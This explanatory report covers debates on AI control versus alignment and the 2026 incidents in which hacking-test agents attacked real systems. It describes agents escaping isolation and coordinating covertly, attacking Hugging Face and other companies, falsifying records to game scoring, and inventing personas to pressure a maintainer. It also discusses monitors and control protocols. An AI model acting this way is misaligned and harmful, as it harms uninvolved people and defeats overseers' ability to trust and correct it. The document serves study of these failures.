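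Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They expected AI to automate AI research gradually, and doubted that more research would always mean faster progress. They cited a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. This is relevant to machine learning because its researchers publish a huge number of papers.

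The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research may become conformist, and it doesn't expect a sudden jump in progress. But it points out that gradual progress can still be fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is steep even though it is continuous.

Both sides also agree that automating part of AI research has limited effects. In their joint text for Asterisk, they wrote that the parts AI can't yet do would become the bottleneck. If the work happens in sequence and AI does half of it instantly, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. At 100%, the bottleneck disappears. So almost all of the acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent.

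The AI Futures Project expects AI to do that work as well. Narayanan and Kapoor think some of it is beyond any program, because a system has to learn from the real world, which doesn't speed up. The AI Futures Project replies that how much experience a system needs depends on how efficiently it learns. ChatGPT had a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, which might be plenty for a system that learned as efficiently as a person.

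When an AI system is improving itself, control depends most on Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits, meaning limits that lie outside the system. Some of these don't apply, since an AI system doesn't need a drug regulator's approval to become a better programmer. Shortages of chips, electricity and useful data matter more, because they limit how capable a system can become before anyone outside the company uses it. AI companies spend enormous sums on easing those shortages, so the shortages might slow self-improvement without preventing it. If self-improvement did succeed inside a company, the remaining external limits would have to constrain a much more capable system than the ones people had practised on.

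More recent evidence suggests that the field is closer to recursive self-improvement than Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025, and they said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to extensive unpublished data when it assessed how far Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold is only an early warning, and doesn't mean that the models could improve themselves without people.

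### Could anyone prove that control is impossible?

The AI Futures Project expects control to fail against superintelligence, but others have tried to prove that it must. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, argues that no program can examine every other program and always determine whether running it would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. For any harmless program P, one could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P finishes. The new program causes harm only if P finishes, so the checker could determine, for every P, whether it finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker can't exist.

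The proof is correct, but it applies to ordinary software, such as word processors, as much as to superintelligence. It shows that no single checker can give the right answer about every possible program. Engineers can still prove that some particular programs are safe, and a cautious checker can reject any program it can't confirm is safe, though it might then reject every system capable enough to be useful. The proof also matters little for limits on what a system can access, since people can keep a program away from a bank's computers without predicting everything it would do there.

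Yampolskiy has a shorter paradox, in which someone orders a perfectly obedient system to disobey. The system disobeys whether it follows the order or ignores it. This proves that no system can obey every conceivable order, but nobody needs one that does. People consider a thermostat under their control even though it can't keep a room at both 15 and 25 degrees at once.

Most of Yampolskiy's case rests on a more substantial argument, that people have limited ability to explain, predict and verify what advanced AI does. He concludes that nobody can *fully* control it. That may well be true, but nobody fully controls aircraft or nuclear power stations either, and Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires only reliable success. The conclusion becomes alarming if a single failure could be both catastrophic and permanent. Yampolskiy thinks it could, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would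 try to keep any system from having enough power to fail that badly.

Aguirre argues, without offering a proof, that people would lose a contest with a faster and more capable system and that competition would weaken the limits on AI. The first argument assumes that the system is working against its overseers and has enough access to make progress. The second is more about companies and governments than machines. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and answer that regulation should stop companies from weakening the limits.

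In *The Problem*, MIRI researchers Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", though they believe a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent systems are very likely to pursue goals, and that those goals are very likely to be wrong. As evidence for the first claim, they cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

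Narayanan and Kapoor think games are misleading evidence because they reward fast calculation, which most real work doesn't. When a task needs superhuman speed, as running a nuclear reactor does, people already build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system. Whether AI will far surpass people who have good tools is an empirical question that can't be settled by any of the proofs.

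### What all five signed

The joint text, from November 2025, grew out of a two-day workshop that CSET held in July 2025. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended. The participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that nobody has solved alignment for current AI systems. They expected AI to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. They therefore agreed that alignment shouldn't be the last or only line of defence, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should give a system enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also said that current AI must not have autonomous control over critical systems, and gave data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions as extreme examples.

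This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position on present systems, and three *AI 2027* authors signed it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted points that their 2025 essay had not stressed. If evaluations often miss misalignment, then deception is an unsolved engineering problem, and passing an evaluation is weak evidence that a system deserves more trust. They also agreed that alignment research deserves investment.

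The two sides still disagreed about more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but expect other control mechanisms to help manage the effects of AI. The *AI 2027* authors agree about weaker systems but think solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI, because they expect the other mechanisms to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Both positions are predictions about systems that didn't exist at the time.

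They also differ on whether people will always need to control AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once somebody has rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control, though they consider that a long way off. They are more afraid of AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but can more easily imagine trusting it with power one day, because they see alignment as something people might finish, after which tight control would matter less. Narayanan and Kapoor see control as a permanent part of living with the technology, and expect that people will still have plenty to do, including controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

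All five want information about safety measures, evaluations and incidents to get out of AI companies quickly. They agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, whether or not it led to superintelligence.

### Why current models seem safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an eight-part case that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. The case draws on capability, alignment and control together, so it gives some idea of how much each contributes.

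On capability, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. On alignment, it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in general without anyone noticing. On control, it thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if it already knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in particular situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model is misaligned in general and nobody knows.

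That last judgement comes closest to answering whether Anthropic could control its own models without alignment. "Somewhat likely" is much weaker than "not particularly hard". Anthropic can still judge the overall risk to be low because it thinks this situation is very unlikely to arise. It also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might be better at acting covertly or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger.

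Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

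Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions during that process.

The review gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because METR judged the risk low without being convinced that the models were aligned. But they argue that people can limit what AI does by restricting its access and strengthening defences, and METR mostly attributed the low risk to the models' limited capabilities. Safeguards that have worked on models too weak to get around them may not work on more capable ones. To support the claim that AI can be controlled without being aligned, Anthropic would need evidence that its safeguards would hold if a model were both misaligned and capable enough to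 do serious harm.

The review fits the AI Futures Project's view that control suits AI near human level and may not last. But it doesn't show that stronger safeguards would fail, because weak evidence for a safeguard isn't evidence against it. It also doesn't show that the models have bad goals. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as those capabilities grow unless alignment or control improves fast enough to compensate. That should worry Narayanan and Kapoor too, since they expect capabilities to keep increasing.

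Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, would give limited capability less of the credit. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which he adapted from an internal document in November, he describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. His view is compatible with the joint text, because a model can behave well even if nobody has a method that would reliably make the next one do so. But if he is right, alignment deserves more credit for the safety of current models than METR gave it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's defences deserve less.

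The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, doubts that good management is enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people's opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard they think AI safety is. If safety mainly takes competent operations and people who care about it, Anthropic can probably achieve it after fixing some of its practices. If it takes much more than that, the outlook is grim for everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about control is in effect that competent operations, supported by good institutions, will be enough.

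### Who has to prove what?

With so little evidence about more capable systems, each side's conclusion depends partly on where it puts the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before more observations settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from future events and more research would remove little of it.

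The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction does not hold. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The group also recalls early March 2020, when some people dismissed warnings of a COVID pandemic because they rested on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China. The AI Futures Project says those people should have acted on their best guess. The group recognises that COVID is a favourable example, since other scares came to nothing. It answers that people should weigh costs and benefits under uncertainty, and not treat an unproven danger as if it had been disproved.

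For speculative risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, and precautions that would be useful even if the risks turn out not to be real. This is sensible if the research produces answers in time. Astronomers could reliably track the asteroid YR4 and knew that further observations would narrow down its path, but researchers who study loss of control have no comparable method. Cotra wrote that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and AI companies may have more capable models by then.

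## What did the 2026 incidents show, and how did each side read them?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked real computer systems outside the tests. All the tests measured how well AI can hack. A tester hides a piece of data, called a flag, in a practice system, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, to see what the models could do without them.

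The agents were expected to try to break into something, since that was their task, but they also attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with it. Most definitions of loss of control exclude these cases, because people regained control without great difficulty or harm, but both camps now had real cases to argue about.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case. In early July, the company gave agents tasks from ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hard hacking tasks. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. A mistake in the test also made some of the tasks the agents received impossible to solve.

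Agents that got stuck found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

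Most of the agents had already found the right answer by a shortcut. They had read that the scoring program would also check how they found it, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the main attack began, and the company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the messages or what they meant.

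OpenAI blamed both its models and its precautions. It found that agents cheated to get higher scores, persisted with impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. One agent hesitated over harming a real company's systems, but carried on after another agent approved it without the authority to do so. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't applied its customer protections or its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests.

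Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to form their own view. They found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also tried to fool the scoring program by tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, and warned that this AI was often unreliable.

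### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases, which it reported on 30 July. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. A much wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic then re-ran parts of three cases, changing the evidence given to the model to see whether it would act differently.

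| Model | What it did outside the test | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. | Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded users' data and deleted records. | It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Clues that it had no permission made attacks much rarer. |
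| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts. | It stopped when it recognised that they were real, but in most re-runs it continued. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth. |

In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. On 9 September, it withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence without the rest of the context, they were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

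Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It also noted that each model worked alone, stuck to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it did. It believes the attacks would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### AISI's test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was then common practice. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the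 project's maintainer. The attempt failed because a maintainer refused to approve the code.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

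Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because agents did much the same in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### Alignment or precautions?

Many safety researchers saw the incidents as a failure of alignment. They reasoned that a company can fix an insecure test environment, but the model would still be willing to attack strangers. OpenAI provides some support for this view, reporting that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model and that the training then reinforced it. This may have encouraged the same behaviour in the hacking tests. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a wider fear that agents will learn to reason covertly,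 making alignment harder and incidents more damaging as capabilities grow. After METR's report, Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* asked whether people should listen to the AI industry's pleas for a slowdown.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked whether the agents would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been easier, and whether they would have resisted being turned off. The other evidence on manipulation is mixed. Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a stranger in AISI's test. In OpenAI's test, one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and another told it not to without explicit consent. Whether the agents would have resisted being turned off remains an open question.

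Alexander also mentions Samuel Hammond's distinction between AI that merely misbehaves, as it did here, and "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. So a writer can find the incidents alarming without thinking the agents had gone rogue.

Security practitioners were more likely to blame the testers. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos said the Hugging Face case was more about containment than about the attacker, and argued that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine who gets hurt. When Anthropic disclosed its cases, McKerchar drew the same lessons from them in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Anthropic later withdrew the explanation reflected in that title, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a model that can't reach a company's systems can't attack them, whether or not it knows they are real.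 Andrew Chipman of the firm ProCircular told eSecurity Planet that OpenAI should have physically separated the test from the public internet.

The engineer Vivek Haldar also thought the hack was more of a systems problem than an alignment problem. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, he objected to accounts of "agent civilizations" that rise and fall, and asked for something more like an air-crash report. Sinha similarly complained that phrases like "rogue agency" misdirect public concern. They have a point, because a reader who pictures a civilisation may overlook the team that saw the first signs in May. But a dry report would still have to explain why about 700 agents joined an attack on a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

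Not every security expert thought OpenAI had been unusually careless. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that this kind of testing had been normal for years, but that models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Similarly, AISI said it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough.

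Schneier reached a gloomier conclusion in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, that attempts at control are futile and policy should turn to defence. That policy is close to what normal-technology writers call resilience, but he favours it because he has given up on control, which they think people can keep.

### "Not going rogue"

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, reject the whole idea of rogue AI in their Noema essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They start from the familiar fear of a machine that pursues a harmless request so single-mindedly that it ruins everything else. They think this fear contradicts itself, because the feared machine would be intelligent enough to cope with anything in the real world, yet unable to notice when circumstances had made its instructions absurd. People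 whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether those plans made sense, and Archer and Suhendra argue that a truly general intelligence would do the same.

They call language models "plot extenders", meaning that a model continues a storyline started by its instructions and earlier text but can't recognise when the storyline itself has stopped making sense. On this view, the Hugging Face attack showed the limits of AI's generality. The models can't take responsibility for their plans because they never make those plans their own.

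This argument fits some of the evidence well. Hundreds of agents spent days attacking a company to satisfy a check that didn't exist, and few seem to have evaluated whether the task was worth doing. But the charge of contradiction depends on the definition of general intelligence. If it includes the ability to drop an absurd plan, a generally intelligent machine can't be the single-minded one that people fear. A system without that ability can still be very good at breaking into computers. Such a system is much of what safety researchers worry about, and Anthropic uses the word "recklessness" for something similar. Archer and Suhendra accept that AI poses real risks, so they disagree with safety researchers more about what the machines are than about whether anyone should worry.

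Some behaviour fits Archer and Suhendra's account less easily. A few of OpenAI's agents considered the attack, judged it unethical and left. Anthropic's research model stopped when it recognised that its targets were real. Archer and Suhendra could say that these models were extending a different plot, in which the hacker has second thoughts, but if refusing to go on also counts as extending a plot, it is hard to think of any behaviour that would count against their theory.

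### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Kapoor and Narayanan responded on 14 September with an essay in which they look for a middle ground between the security and safety communities. They call the incidents primarily a security story. They say OpenAI didn't protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan want people to identify the specific harms that rogue agents could cause and deal with each one. They say safety researchers instead treat rogue agents as inherently catastrophic, because those researchers assume that such agents could cause an endless list of harms. The past few months have convinced Kapoor and Narayanan that cyberattacks are urgent, because agents can carry them out by themselves. They want similar investment in defences against other specific risks, such as biological weapons and military AI.

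The July incidents give this approach mixed support. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was ordinary hacking, which would be near the top of anyone's list of harms. OpenAI had expected hacking and had built an isolated environment because of it, but its leaders hadn't expected agents on separate tasks to pool their work, which made the attack much more powerful. A list of harms is therefore useful for deciding what to defend, but may be less useful for predicting how an attack will happen.

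Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with security practitioners who think that old methods are enough. They write that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest in it. They want research into better methods, practical tools based on existing methods, and organisational changes to ensure that people use the tools. They are "cautiously optimistic" that AI control can then keep up with AI's capabilities. They had sounded more confident a year earlier, when they remarked that control didn't seem particularly hard, though they had never said it would happen without effort.

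They also think that extra investment is likely to do more good in control than in alignment, though they aren't claiming that control matters more overall. OpenAI had already built monitors that read its models' reasoning, but hadn't run them on these tests. It later calculated that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Extending an existing tool costs little. Alignment looks harder, since Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause.

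The case for spending more gets weaker as companies take the cheap precautions. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all tests in which models of that capability or higher can use tools, so more spending wouldn't produce the same gain again. Alignment work also had some success. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that wasn't used in the training.

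Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Compensating Hugging Face might not have cost OpenAI much, because the damage was limited. Perhaps for that reason, Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they describe as a key way to slow companies that are used to moving fast and breaking things. Such standards might address failures like OpenAI's missed warning in May, when the company had the information it needed but it didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

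### What they concede and what they defend

Kapoor and Narayanan admit they made several mistakes in their 2025 essay. They neglected the risks of development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, so they didn't expect such fast progress in particular fields like hacking.

The first two mistakes matter most for their account of control. They had expected organisations to give a system more power only as it earned their trust. But in July the agents got their power during a test of how dangerous they were, although nobody had decided to trust them.

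Kapoor and Narayanan also say that many of their claims have held up, especially what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour becomes apparent gradually enough for people to react. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely even though the harm was small, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping up the pressure on companies.

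The harm was small, but the incidents were "early" only relative to what AI may be able to do later. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities.

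Luck also helped keep the harm small. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code in AISI's case, and Anthropic's re-runs suggest its research model could easily have carried on. People can only judge how well agents hide by studying the ones they have caught. Anthropic's search of 481 million records is some reassurance that it hasn't missed many serious cases, though its first search had missed one.

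### Replies from the safety side

Several safety researchers answered part of this argument, some before the essay appeared and some after. Anthropic wrote five days before it that secure infrastructure will only ever be one of several layers, and that a model should behave properly when the other layers fail. The incidents show that a company can lose control of the AI systems of 2026, but they can't test the AI Futures Project's prediction that control without alignment will fail once AI is far more capable.

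AISI (2026) came closest to accepting both sides' readings in its October follow-up. It called protective measures essential and said that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It then investigated alignment as a separate cause, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. A company can't fully isolate an agent that does office work, because the agent needs access to email and files. This is a good reason to doubt that better isolation is enough, though Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that it is.

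### Telling the explanations apart

Much of the cited evidence doesn't distinguish between alignment and precautions. Everyone would expect a fully isolated agent to do no harm outside its test. Isolation would have prevented the incidents, which shows that it is a good remedy but not that the models were well aligned.

Comparing different models in the same environment is more informative. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. All the models had internet access, so the environment alone can't explain the difference. Alignment is one possible explanation, but some of the other models may have lacked the skill or persistence to take such actions.

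Another approach is to keep the model the same and change what it knows. If it attacked only because it took real people for simulated ones, it should stop when given evidence that they are real. Opus 4.7 responded well to clues that it had no permission, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of what it did. Mythos 5 mostly didn't respond to signs that its targets were real. In simulated versions of AISI's test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) found that it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in other companies' models. This is strong evidence that the models didn't just make an honest mistake.

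When OpenAI tested the model with its ordinary protections, the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into the systems around it during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan, but the number of agents matters too. If a company runs 20,000 agents and one in 20 would try to break in, a hundredfold reduction lowers the number that try from 1,000 to ten. In July, hundreds of agents used what a few had discovered, so ten might be enough to start an attack, although monitors would have far fewer to catch.

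Newer models behave better, but it isn't clear why. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Over ten independent runs, either newer model would still have about a 97% chance of doing something severely harmful at least once. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

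The dispute is hard to settle with replicas because the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model has stated that it is in a simulation, because models also gave invalid reasons for concluding this. That is sensible for finding problems, but it doesn't show how often the same model would attack real people.

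Records from real work would help more. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones. The log would be most useful if it included attempts that precautions stopped. If agents in well-secured systems rarely try to get out, the summer's incidents had a lot to do with impossible tasks and unusual test conditions. If they keep trying, only the precautions are preventing another attack, and companies would need to know how long those precautions will hold.

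## Do the two sides' claims about controllability contradict each other?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that keeping AI under control needs no breakthroughs, and MIRI says that it needs them. The two claims might not contradict each other, because writers on AI have given "control" at least half a dozen meanings. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to tell whether people really disagree or are only using a word differently.

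### The man and the squirrel

Chalmers starts with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it at some point. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so people have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

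Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. To test for this, the people arguing stop using the word and look for a claim that they still disagree about, and that would at least partly settle the original argument if resolved. If they find one, the dispute has substance; otherwise it is probably verbal. For example, people who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can give up the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed his ex-wife, while those who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they have no other disagreement.

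The test can fail for very basic words. If a language had only one moral word, "good", its speakers couldn't state a moral disagreement without it. "Control" isn't that basic, since English also has "stop", "correct", "restrict" and "overrule".

The question of whether the hotel chain lost control of its agent resembles the one about the squirrel. Stix and colleagues would call the deleted database a deviation, and someone applying the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would call it a loss of control. They would agree about what the agent did, what it cost and how quickly the engineer stopped it. Chalmers points out that such a dispute can still matter, especially in law. If companies had to report every loss of control, the definition would determine whether the hotel chain had to report the deletion.

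Chalmers also suggests giving each meaning its own label. Here, control₁ means that an AI system reliably does what people intend, which is close to Russell's usage. Control₂ means that people can limit the harm the system does, whatever its goals are, which is close to Redwood's. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can control AI without aligning it. This is nearly a contradiction if "control" means control₁, because a system that reliably does what people intend is already aligned. Anyone who rejects the claim for that reason alone is having a verbal dispute with them.

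If "control" means control₂, the claim is a prediction that could turn out to be false. The AI Futures Project understood it in this sense and still rejected it for very capable AI, so that disagreement isn't about what the word means.

### Five pairs of claims

Control is relative to who has it and at what level, as Chin and colleagues argue, so a fair comparison requires specifying who is supposed to act, on which AI, by what means and for how long. The table does this for five pairs of claims without using the word "control" for what people do to AI.

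| Subject | Normal-technology claim | Safety claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and superintelligence | For the foreseeable future, people and organisations can stop, correct and restrict AI much more advanced than today's, using permissions, monitoring and rules. | With today's methods, nobody could reliably stop, correct or restrict AI far more capable than any human, and a single lasting failure could be fatal. | Different in scope |
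| Limits outside the system | For as far ahead as anyone can plan, companies and governments can withhold access and authority from AI, even if it improves itself and has the wrong goals. | Companies and governments can use the same limits to buy time while AI is near human level, but the limits will fail well beyond that level if its goals are wrong. | Open factual conflict |
| Where harm arises | Users, companies and governments can prevent harm from AI, however capable it is, through their decisions about deploying it (the view in 2025). | AI companies must also prevent harm from their most capable models earlier, through alignment and security, whenever they train, test or use them internally. | Narrowed since 2025 |
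| Who sets the pace | Over the coming decades, legislatures, regulators and firms will adapt well enough, through ordinary rules and policies, to keep people in charge of advanced AI. | Within about ten years, the fastest adopters will have AI far beyond human level, before slower institutions have rules that could restrain it. | Open factual conflict |
| Critical systems | For now, governments and companies should not allow today's AI to run critical systems by itself. | The same. | Agreed |

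None of the five turns out to be wholly verbal, which is unsurprising because both sides have explained their positions at length. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* says that anyone who dismisses a philosophical debate as merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, because the charge implies that careful people have been arguing about nothing.

### A tool and a superintelligence

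The claims about tools and superintelligence can both be true. Suppose AI improves for 30 years but never gets far ahead of people who use AI. People might keep all AI within limits, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. MIRI could still be right that if somebody had built a superintelligence, nobody could have restricted it.

A remaining factual question is whether and when AI will get that far ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor can seem to avoid it because they call superintelligence incoherent and don't say when the "foreseeable future" ends. They compare themselves to somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who couldn't usefully have predicted electricity. The AI Futures Project couldn't get a date from them and guessed from this comparison that they meant 50 to 100 years.

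Dropping the word "superintelligence" also helps. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* mostly uses "strong AGI" instead, and in it Narayanan and Kapoor give dates. They say the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also expect people to be better than the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think superintelligence is more likely than not within the next decade. These forecasts contradict each other, but they are about what AI will be able to do and only indirectly about whether people can restrict it.

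MIRI also says that developers have very limited ability to control AI now. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it as well as on the sentence they dispute. If MIRI means that developers can't reliably choose a model's goals, Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they signed a statement saying that alignment is unsolved. If MIRI means that developers can't restrict what a model can access, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, since they think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

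### Limits that hold or fail

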